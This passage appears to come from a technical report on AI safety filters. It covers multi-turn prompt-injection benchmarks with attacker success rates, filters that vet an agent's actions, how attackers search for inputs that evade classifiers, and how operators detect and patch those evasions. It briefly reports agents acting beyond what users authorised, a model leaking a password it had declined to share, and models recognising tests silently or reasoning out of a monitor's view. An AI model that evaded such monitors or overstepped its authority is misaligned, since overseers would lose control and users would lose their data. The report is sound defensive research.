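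Some security filters handle conversations much better than others. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), Qwen3Guard had an AUC of 0.997 on conversations written by people, while a small version of Llama Guard 3 had 0.695. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured how much a test misses if it stops after one message. Their benchmark has 21 scenarios, in which an AI model does a job such as reviewing expenses or drafting replies to support tickets. A second model plays the attacker and controls part of the input. The attacker can try up to 15 times, and after each round it sees the defender's response and the scorer's feedback. Three models took turns in both roles, and each pairing played every scenario five times, for 945 battles in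 total.

In the conference abstract, Jain and colleagues reported success rates of 0 to 1 per cent after the first round and 8.3 to 19.0 per cent after 15 rounds. A later version of the paper gives 7.9 to 16.8 per cent after 15 rounds. The difference amounts to 13 battles, apparently ones that ended early without meeting the later version's definition of success. The later figures, in per cent, are:

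| Rounds counted | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 6.7 | 13.0 |
| 15 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 16.8 |

The overall success rate was still rising when the battles ended, so more rounds would probably have produced more successes.

Each round was a new session for the defender, and only the attacker retained information from earlier rounds. The benchmark therefore represents someone who opens a new chat for every attempt. Its results don't show that a long conversation gradually weakens a model's defenses.

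In a separate test on three scenarios, attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the responses succeeded in 13 of 36 battles. Attackers without that history also had 15 attempts but succeeded in none of 36. This small test suggests that an attacker's success depends heavily on learning from failures, not just on the number of attempts.

Jain and colleagues also tested defenders that remembered earlier rounds, which is closer to what a filter gains from reading a whole conversation. With the attacker's instructions unchanged, successful attacks fell from 31 of 54 battles to 17. Almost all of the improvement came from one scenario, in which the defender lists action items from a meeting transcript. Successful attacks there fell from 13 of 18 to 1, while in the other two scenarios combined they fell only from 18 of 36 to 16.

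The attackers in that comparison had instructions written for defenders without memory. When Jain and colleagues gave them instructions for a continuing conversation, they succeeded in 8 of 54 battles against defenders with memory and 2 of 54 against defenders without it. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a defender's memory can also help an attacker.

The results apply to filters only indirectly, because all the defenders were models doing a task, not separate filters. Still, they show that a test with one message per attack can make a vulnerable system look almost unbreakable. They also show that conversation history is less useful against an attacker who keeps starting new chats, because each chat contains little of it. Detecting such an attacker requires looking for patterns across sessions.

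### Where a text came from

*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) points out that a filter that scores only the user's prompt can't detect instructions planted in a retrieved document. Even a filter or model that reads the document needs a way to distinguish trusted text from untrusted text.

In six of their scenarios, Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the defender to trust the main part of its input over later additions that contradicted it. Successful attacks fell from 110 of 270 to 70 of 270, but the effect varied between scenarios. In the two scenarios where the attacker presented its text as having authority it lacked, successes fell from 23 of 90 to none. All 23 had been against Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the paragraph corrected a weakness of one model. In a scenario where the defender had to protect another user's password, attackers succeeded in 18 of 45 battles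 with or without the paragraph.

The paragraph requires the model to infer a text's origin from its position and content. This can cause errors on legitimate documents, because a genuine correction usually comes after the text it corrects. An application often has a record of where each piece of text came from, so it can pass this to the filter in a label that the document's author can't edit.

When one AI agent delegates work to another, the second agent receives the first agent's instruction where a user's request would normally be, so the task can appear to have the user's authority. In Claude Code, Anthropic therefore checks a task when it is delegated, while the filter can still compare it with the user's request. It checks again when the second agent returns its results, because that agent may have been manipulated by something it read.

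### What the model is about to do

A filter can also assess an action just before it happens. This requires information about what the user asked for and what the action would do, but it may not require everything that led up to the action.

The automatic filter in Claude Code receives the user's messages and the commands the agent is trying to run. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they might mislead the filter into a bad decision. It also removes the files, web pages and other results the agent has read, where planted instructions are most likely to appear. If instructions on a web page lead the agent to try to send private data to a stranger, the filter receives only that command and the user's messages, which contain no request to send the data.

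When Anthropic restored the explanations and results, the filter did worse on a test of actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. A version that saw only the commands missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things users had plainly requested. The user's messages therefore helped the filter, but much of the other context made it worse overall.

The filter still missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent was overeager, with no attacker involved. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. The filter also wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's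 history.

Facts from outside the conversation can help a filter detect attacks. Sending code to a team's private repository is routine, but sending it to a public one may be a leak, and the command alone may not show which kind of repository it is. In August 2026 Anthropic described a test in which the safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the filter, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository was public and whether it contained unsaved work. The miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught.

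Google uses a similar approach in Chrome. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a second model that compares each action the browsing agent proposes with the user's goal. The second model receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web content, so a malicious page can't address it directly. Parker acknowledges that this gives it less context, but notes that its job is also simpler because it only approves or rejects actions. He gives no success rates for the design. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) likewise lists a separate check before its always-on agents act.

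### When more context costs too much or misleads the filter

Reading a whole conversation can be expensive. A standard transformer compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of comparisons. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, give the example of 24 turns with 256 tokens each:

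all turns together: (24 × 256)² ≈ 37.7 million comparisons per layer

each turn separately: 24 × 256² ≈ 1.6 million comparisons per layer

Hu and colleagues at the security company Zscaler built a detector that processes each turn separately and condenses it into a numerical summary. A second, smaller network compares the summaries and can go back to individual words for more detail. On 14,038 test conversations, the detector caught 92.1 per cent of the jailbreaks, and 95.9 per cent of its alarms were correct. They report that it beat Claude Opus 4.7 with half the false alarm rate.

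The detector keeps only the latest 24 turns and at most 256 tokens of each, so it misses the start of a longer conversation and the end of a longer message. An operator could store a running summary of earlier turns, but whatever writes the summary must select the details that may matter later.

A filter that checks a conversation after every turn also rereads a lot of text. If it starts from the beginning each time, it reads 1 + 2 + … + 24 = 300 turns over a 24-turn conversation. Storing the results of earlier computation avoids much of this work, and Cunningham and colleagues relied on this to make their exchange classifier practical to run.

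Even harmless context can lead a filter to the wrong verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) examines retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which an application looks up documents and adds them to the user's question. The study added five harmless Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful questions and compared the verdicts of five guardrails with and without the passages. The passages didn't make the questions any less harmful, so the verdicts should have stayed the same.

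On average, 10.9 per cent of the verdicts on questions changed, and 72 per cent of those changes were from right to wrong. The share that changed ranged from 3 per cent for the most stable guardrail to 24 per cent for Llama Guard 4. When the guardrails judged answers instead, 8.4 per cent of verdicts changed. The researchers checked 150 of these changes by hand, and 64 per cent were from right to wrong.

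A single passage was enough to change many of the guardrails' verdicts, and further passages added little, so length wasn't the main cause. Asking the guardrails to reason for longer, or telling them about the added documents, helped only slightly. An operator should therefore test a filter with the documents it will see in use, and leave out any context that doesn't improve its verdicts.

A low rate of changed verdicts is not always good, however. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) uses almost the same measure for a different purpose. It gives a judging model a short explanation of an unfamiliar term and counts how often the verdict changes:

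sensitivity = verdicts that change when the explanation is added / all verdicts

A judge that didn't know the term may need to change its verdict, so a sensitivity of zero could mean it ignores useful information. Sensitivity is informative only if a tester also records how many changes were corrections and how many were new mistakes.

Context also creates privacy risks. A filter can use old conversations only if someone stores them, and they may contain medical questions or company secrets. In one of Jain and colleagues' scenarios, a coding assistant had access to more than it needed, because its context included a previous user's password. In a follow-up test with 60 battles per model, attackers obtained the password from Claude Opus 4.6 in 30, from GPT-5.4 in 6 and from Gemini 2.5 Pro in 3. In one battle, Opus declined to share the password and then included it in a technical explanation.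 The safest approach is to keep one user's data out of another user's session. A filter can often work with a single fact, such as "this account has permission", instead of the records behind it.

### Why permission needs a record outside the conversation

Anyone can claim to have permission, which is why the claim worked so often in the Talos logs. A claim is useful evidence only if honest people make it more often than attackers do. In general,

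odds that a user is honest, given the evidence = odds before × [P(evidence | honest) / P(evidence | attacker)]

Suppose 1,000 people ask for help with security testing, 900 of them honest and 100 of them attackers. If all 1,000 say they have permission, the claim doesn't distinguish the two groups, and the odds that a user is honest remain 9 to 1. Now suppose a check against company records confirms 90 per cent of the honest users but only 1 per cent of the attackers. Honest users are 90 times as likely as attackers to be confirmed, so the odds that a confirmed user is honest rise to 810 to 1. The check also leaves 90 honest users unconfirmed.

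OpenAI has moved towards this kind of check for cybersecurity work. Its *trusted access for cyber* acknowledges that the company's automated monitors may also affect legitimate security professionals. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (April 2026) described a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets access.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes rules under which approved defenders get fewer refusals from the company's classifiers when they analyse malware or check that a fix works. The safeguards still block activities such as stealing credentials or attacking other people's systems. People with access to the most permissive models must also protect their accounts against phishing, because anyone who stole an account would gain its owner's privileges.

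A user's identity doesn't show what they are authorised to do. For example, a real security tester may have permission to test one company's website but not its supplier's. OpenAI says it needs more confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting, and whether the work is authorised. Checking the last two requires a record of the agreed targets that the system owner has confirmed, ideally with an end date.

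The application should look up this record using the person's signed-in account. If the model relies on the conversation instead, an attacker can supply a false job title, a forged letter or an earlier message that appears to grant approval. Similarly, the accounts department should call the supplier on the number it has on file, because a fraudster could answer the number given in the email.

Some actions are dangerous enough that nothing in the conversation should authorize them. The automatic check in Claude Code never approves sending private code or passwords to an outside destination, even at the user's request. A user who wants to send them has to leave automatic mode or run the command personally, steps that a planted instruction can't trigger.

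Records can also be wrong. A former employee may still have access, an approved user may misuse it, and an honest student or independent researcher may have no organisation to vouch for them. Operators need to remove old permissions promptly and offer unverified people a way to get help with lower-risk tasks. They also need to protect the identity documents they collect, which a thief could use to impersonate someone elsewhere.

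## What does continuous monitoring add?

Continuous monitoring can reveal an attack through its failed attempts, and it helps an operator find and repair a filter's misses after release. The input that gets past a filter may raise no alarm, but an attacker often has to try many others first, and each gives the operator a chance to notice the attack. Monitoring reveals much less about attackers who practise on another model, and the filter stays vulnerable to a miss until someone finds and repairs it.

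### Why a search is easier to notice than its last attempt

Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. Suppose an attacker makes 200 attempts, and each has a 5 per cent chance of raising an alert, independently of the others. The chance that none of them does is

0.95²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004, or about 0.004 per cent

An alert that notices only one attempt in 20 would therefore almost always reveal a search of this length. Shorter searches are much harder to notice:

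| Attempts | Chance of no alert |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 95% |
| 21 | 34% |
| 46 | 9% |
| 200 | 0.004% |

The two middle rows are the shortest and longest median searches in Nasr and colleagues' successful attacks on Gemini agents behind detectors.

One attacker's attempts resemble each other, so real attempts are not independent. Suppose half of all attackers use a style that raises an alert on 10 per cent of attempts, and the other half use a style that never raises one. The average is still 5 per cent, but a search of 200 attempts now has about a 50 per cent chance of raising no alert. Attackers also learn from each block, so their attempts may become harder to notice as the search goes on.

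The alert must also come in time. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of triggering an alert, the first alert comes after 20 attempts on average. An automated search could make the remaining 180 of 200 attempts within minutes, long before an analyst opens the case. After several alerts, the application can automatically slow the account down and let a person decide whether to suspend it.

### Linking attempts that belong together

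A single alert is weak evidence of an attack because honest users cause most alerts. Suppose 100,000 honest users each send 200 messages, and the system wrongly raises an alert on 0.1 per cent of messages. About 18,000 users will cause at least one alert, but only about 110 will cause three or more. The attacker with 200 attempts would cause three or more 99.8 per cent of the time. In practice, some honest users will cause repeated alerts. For example, a nurse who asks about overdoses will probably ask again. The real number of honest users with three or more alerts would therefore be higher.

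Counting alerts per user works only if the operator knows which attempts came from the same person. If the 200 attempts come from 100 accounts with two attempts each, no account can reach three alerts.

Query-pattern detection links attempts by their content. An attacker searching for an input that passes the filter usually sends many versions of one request. A detector can turn each input into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then count how many recent inputs from any account lie close to it. But ordinary traffic is also repetitive. A class of students may ask about the same homework, and a company's software may send the same template thousands of times a day. Similarity is therefore more useful when combined with another sign, such as several blocked inputs in the group. An attacker can also reword each attempt completely, although this makes it harder to learn which change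 helped.

Any method of linking requires the operator to store information about users. A detector that keeps one day of traffic will miss a search spread over a month, but keeping logs longer exposes more people if someone steals them. One compromise is to keep verdicts and numerical summaries for most traffic, and the full text only for flagged cases and a small sample, with strict limits on who can read that text and a fixed date for deleting it. The summaries also need protection because they can reveal something about the original text.

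An operator's logs don't show a search that an attacker ran on another model. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*, tested filters with an automated attack that considered up to 25,600 variations of each prompt. An attacker who ran such a search on their own copy of a public guardrail would send the operator only the finished input, which in the example above has a 95 per cent chance of raising no alert. An input that evades one filter often fails against another, so the attacker may need more than one submission, but three submissions would still have an 86 per cent chance of raising no alert.

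### Why counting blocks can't measure misses

Suppose a filter blocked 500 attacks last month and 300 this month. The drop has at least two possible explanations:

| | Attacks | Blocked | Missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Last month | 600 | 500 | 100 |
| This month, if there were fewer attacks | 360 | 300 | 60 |
| This month, if attackers got better at evasion | 600 | 300 | 300 |

The miss rate is 17 per cent in one case and 50 per cent in the other, but the operator sees the same number of blocks in both. To tell the two cases apart, someone must examine traffic that the filter passed.

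A purely random sample is expensive when harm is rare. If one passed exchange in 20,000 is harmful, reviewers have to read about 60,000 of them for a 95 per cent chance of finding even one. At two minutes each, that takes 2,000 hours. Operators can save time by sampling suspicious groups more heavily and scaling up the results for each group. Here is an invented example with a million passed exchanges:

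| Passed exchanges | Number | Reviewed | Found harmful | Estimated misses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Score just below the threshold | 2,000 | 500 | 10 | about 40 |
| All others | 998,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 to about 3,000 |

Even if a sample of 1,000 exchanges contains no harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, which would mean nearly 3,000 misses among the rest. All the confirmed cases come from the borderline group, but nearly all the uncertainty is in the group the filter passed with confidence. The sample of uncertain phishing pages described earlier could not give a miss rate for the same reason.

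Operators can supplement sampling with planted tests, sending known attacks through the live system and counting how many it catches. These tests quickly reveal a new software fault, but not attacks nobody has thought of. Reviewers should also sample blocked traffic to measure false alarms and learn what attackers are trying.

Operators then need to confirm an apparent miss, because the label may be wrong. Lee and colleagues list five prompts that their filter passed although test collections labelled them harmful. One asks how to frighten children with a false claim about cancer. The other four ask for forecasts or investment tips, such as the price of gold over the next five years. An operator whose rules allow such questions would make the filter worse by training it to block them.

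### From a confirmed miss to an updated filter

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for updating a guardrail with 1.7 billion parameters. The security company Sangfor, which employs some of the researchers, has used the system in production since April 2026. Sangfor's staff learn of new jailbreak techniques from customers, internal red-teaming, research papers and security forums. They learn of new harmful subjects mostly from customers. For example, a bank might report that the guardrail let through requests for help with gambling.

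The system also looks for subjects that nobody has reported. It gives each exchange a novelty score, which is its average distance from the ten most similar training examples. It keeps exchanges that score above the 99th percentile for the training data, groups similar ones together, and sends a group to staff once it has at least 30 members. This can find harmful exchanges that the guardrail passed with complete confidence. It can't tell whether a new subject is harmful, so staff have to decide. It also misses attacks that someone uses only a few times, because they never form a group of 30.

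After staff confirm a threat, language models write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. The system checks the examples, trains a new version and tests it. A typical round takes 16 hours, including two hours of staff time, or 24 hours if the new version needs corrective training. Sangfor's staff previously needed 40 to 90 hours. The system handled 14 of 15 new threats between April and June 2026. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, which went to staff after two failed rounds.

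These times leave out the period before anyone noticed the threat. The total number of successful attacks is roughly

successes = successes per day × (days to discover + days to repair and release)

Suppose an evasion works 20 times a day, and the operator takes ten days to discover it and three more to repair it. The evasion succeeds 260 times in total. Cutting the repair to one day reduces the total to 220. Discovering the evasion five days sooner reduces it to 160, even if the repair still takes three days. Ming and colleagues likewise say that the pace now depends on how quickly threats surface and pass release review.

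Their results also suggest that updating a filter against one threat does little to help it catch the next. They report F1, a score that combines precision and recall and reaches 100 for a perfect filter. On prompts disguised with mathematical notation, the original filter scored 58. After five updates aimed at other threats it scored 69, and the sixth update, aimed at this disguise, raised it to 97. Scores for gambling requests similarly rose from 52 to 60 over three unrelated updates, then to 99 after a targeted one. Fast updates limit how long an evasion works, but the first people to use a new evasion will probably still succeed.

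Some systems update on a schedule instead. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a guardrail that refreshes its reference material at an interval the operator chooses, such as weekly or monthly, using public jailbreak collections, research papers and its own feedback. With monthly updates, the average delay between an attack's publication and the next update is about two weeks. The system also uses popularity as a rough guide to a collection's quality, but a popular collection can still contain wrong labels.

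### When an update is ready for release

An update can fix one kind of error and worsen another. Ming and colleagues compared several ways of choosing training examples for two of their updates, with these results in per cent:

| Training examples | Gambling: missed | Gambling: false alarms | Role-play: missed | Role-play: false alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (original guardrail) | 57.4 | 17.8 | 2.6 | 66.9 |
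| Only those the old version found hard | 10.1 | 8.8 | 10.6 | 3.1 |
| Hard ones and some easy ones | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| All 4,000 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.4 |

The original guardrail missed few harmful requests framed as role-play, but only because it flagged two-thirds of the harmless ones too. Training on just the hard examples fixed most of these false alarms but quadrupled the misses. Adding easy examples corrected this, so an operator shouldn't retrain a filter only on its mistakes.

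Sangfor's system releases a new version if that version scores at least 95 on the new threat and no more than 5 points below the previous version on any earlier threat. If the score on the new threat is below 90, the system writes new training examples. In all other cases, it tries corrective training first.

The F1 score is a risky basis for this decision because it merges misses and false alarms:

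F1 = 100 × 2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + false alarms)

In a test with 100 harmful and 100 harmless inputs, a filter that catches every harmful input but also flags ten harmless ones scores 100 × 200/210 = 95.2. That would meet the target for a new threat, but a false alarm rate of 10 per cent would mean about 100,000 false alarms in a million exchanges. Separate limits for detection and false alarms are safer than a single score. An operator might require a new version to catch 95 per cent of the new attacks, lose no more than one point on any older kind, and flag no more than 0.1 per cent of a fresh sample of harmless traffic.

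A rule that compares each version only with the one before can also allow a slow decline. A guardrail that lost 4 points at each of five releases would meet Sangfor's limit every time but lose 20 points in total. The published scores show no such decline. After six updates, the guardrail scored higher than the original on five of six public benchmarks and 0.2 points lower on the other. Also comparing every candidate with a fixed older version would catch a slow decline.

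Before releasing a new version of a filter, the operator can run it on live traffic without letting it block anything, as Anthropic did with its cascade. Reviewers then need to read only a sample of the cases where the old and new versions disagree. This delays the release, so a filter that protects against severe harm may need a temporary measure.

### Adding observed evasions without retraining

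Lee and colleagues tested one such measure in October 2026 with a filter called LADE. When a language model starts an answer, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming first. LADE reads these probabilities for 500 tokens that helped separate harmful from harmless requests in a sample. It then compares the resulting list of numbers with stored lists from known harmful requests, called the reference set:

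flag the request if its average distance to the five nearest stored requests is at most τ

To update LADE, the researchers took prompts that had evaded it and stored their numbers in a second reference set. LADE then flagged any request close to either set. This needed no retraining, and it worked well on other prompts made with the same attack method:

| | Original | With observed evasions |
|---|---:|---:|
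| New prompts from the same method, caught | 42.0% | 93.5% |
| Other harmful requests, caught | 92.7% | 94.6% |
| Harmless requests, flagged | 2.2% | 5.4% |

The false alarm rate more than doubled, which would add about 32,000 false alarms per million harmless exchanges. Retraining can reduce both kinds of error, but adding stored evasions in this way can only widen the region that LADE flags. An operator who keeps adding them without removing old ones will get more and more false alarms.

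Lee and colleagues then let an attacker with full knowledge of LADE develop new prompts against the updated version, and its catch rate fell from 96 to 48 per cent. The update still helped, since the original version caught only 24 per cent under the same attack. But the original had also caught 48 per cent when the attacker first adapted to it, so the new prompts cancelled most of the gain. The researchers warn that the method doesn't guarantee protection against unseen adaptive attacks.

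The evidence supports using LADE's update method as a temporary measure. It could stop people from reusing a known evasion while the operator retrains the filter, if the operator can tolerate the extra false alarms. The method also requires access to the model's output probabilities, which some providers restrict. Full access may not be necessary, because in a further test the 20 most likely first tokens were enough to reproduce all but one of 6,999 decisions.

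### Keeping attackers out of the training data

Retraining on live traffic exposes a filter to poisoning, as in the 2008 spam experiment described earlier. The risk is higher if the update process automatically accepts users' reports or the filter's own verdicts as correct.

Ming and colleagues kept human confirmation at the start of each update to make the process hard to poison. This check is especially important because the system expands as few as 30 confirmed examples into about 4,000, so one wrong decision can affect thousands of labels. Counting separate accounts instead of messages would also make it harder for one person to fake a widespread threat.

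Human reviewers can be fooled, so an operator also needs a way to undo an update. Sangfor's system trains every version from the same base model on all the data it has kept, instead of continuing from the last version. If a new version fails its tests, staff can discard it with no lasting effect. If staff discover corrupted examples months later, they have to remove those examples and retrain, because every version trained since they were added will have learned from them. The tests should use examples that staff have checked and stored separately, or the same corrupted labels could make a bad update look good.

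### Monitors that translate internal activity into text

Monitoring can also cover what happens inside the model after a request passes the input filter. An activation probe checks for a topic or trait that its developers chose in advance, such as whether an exchange concerns weapons. A newer kind of tool describes the model's activations in words, which could alert a reviewer to a problem that no probe was trained to find.

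*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes such a tool, built at Anthropic from two language models. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards a close match between the original and the reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation. Training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped reveal cases in which the model had recognised a test without saying so.

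Anthropic now has monitors in production that work by translating a model's internal activity into text. In December 2026, however, Lindsey (2026) said in *Interpretability team priorities update* that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. He explains that the company wants them because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so a monitor that reads only their text may miss more. Anthropic found this with Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

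AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) likewise describes many techniques for monitoring AI systems as new, with poorly understood limits. Both the primer and Lindsey's update mainly concern models that misbehave, not attackers who evade input filters, and neither establishes how many evasions such a monitor would catch. For now, an operator can reasonably escalate an exchange over a suspicious description, but a harmless-looking description isn't enough reason to clear an exchange that another filter has flagged.
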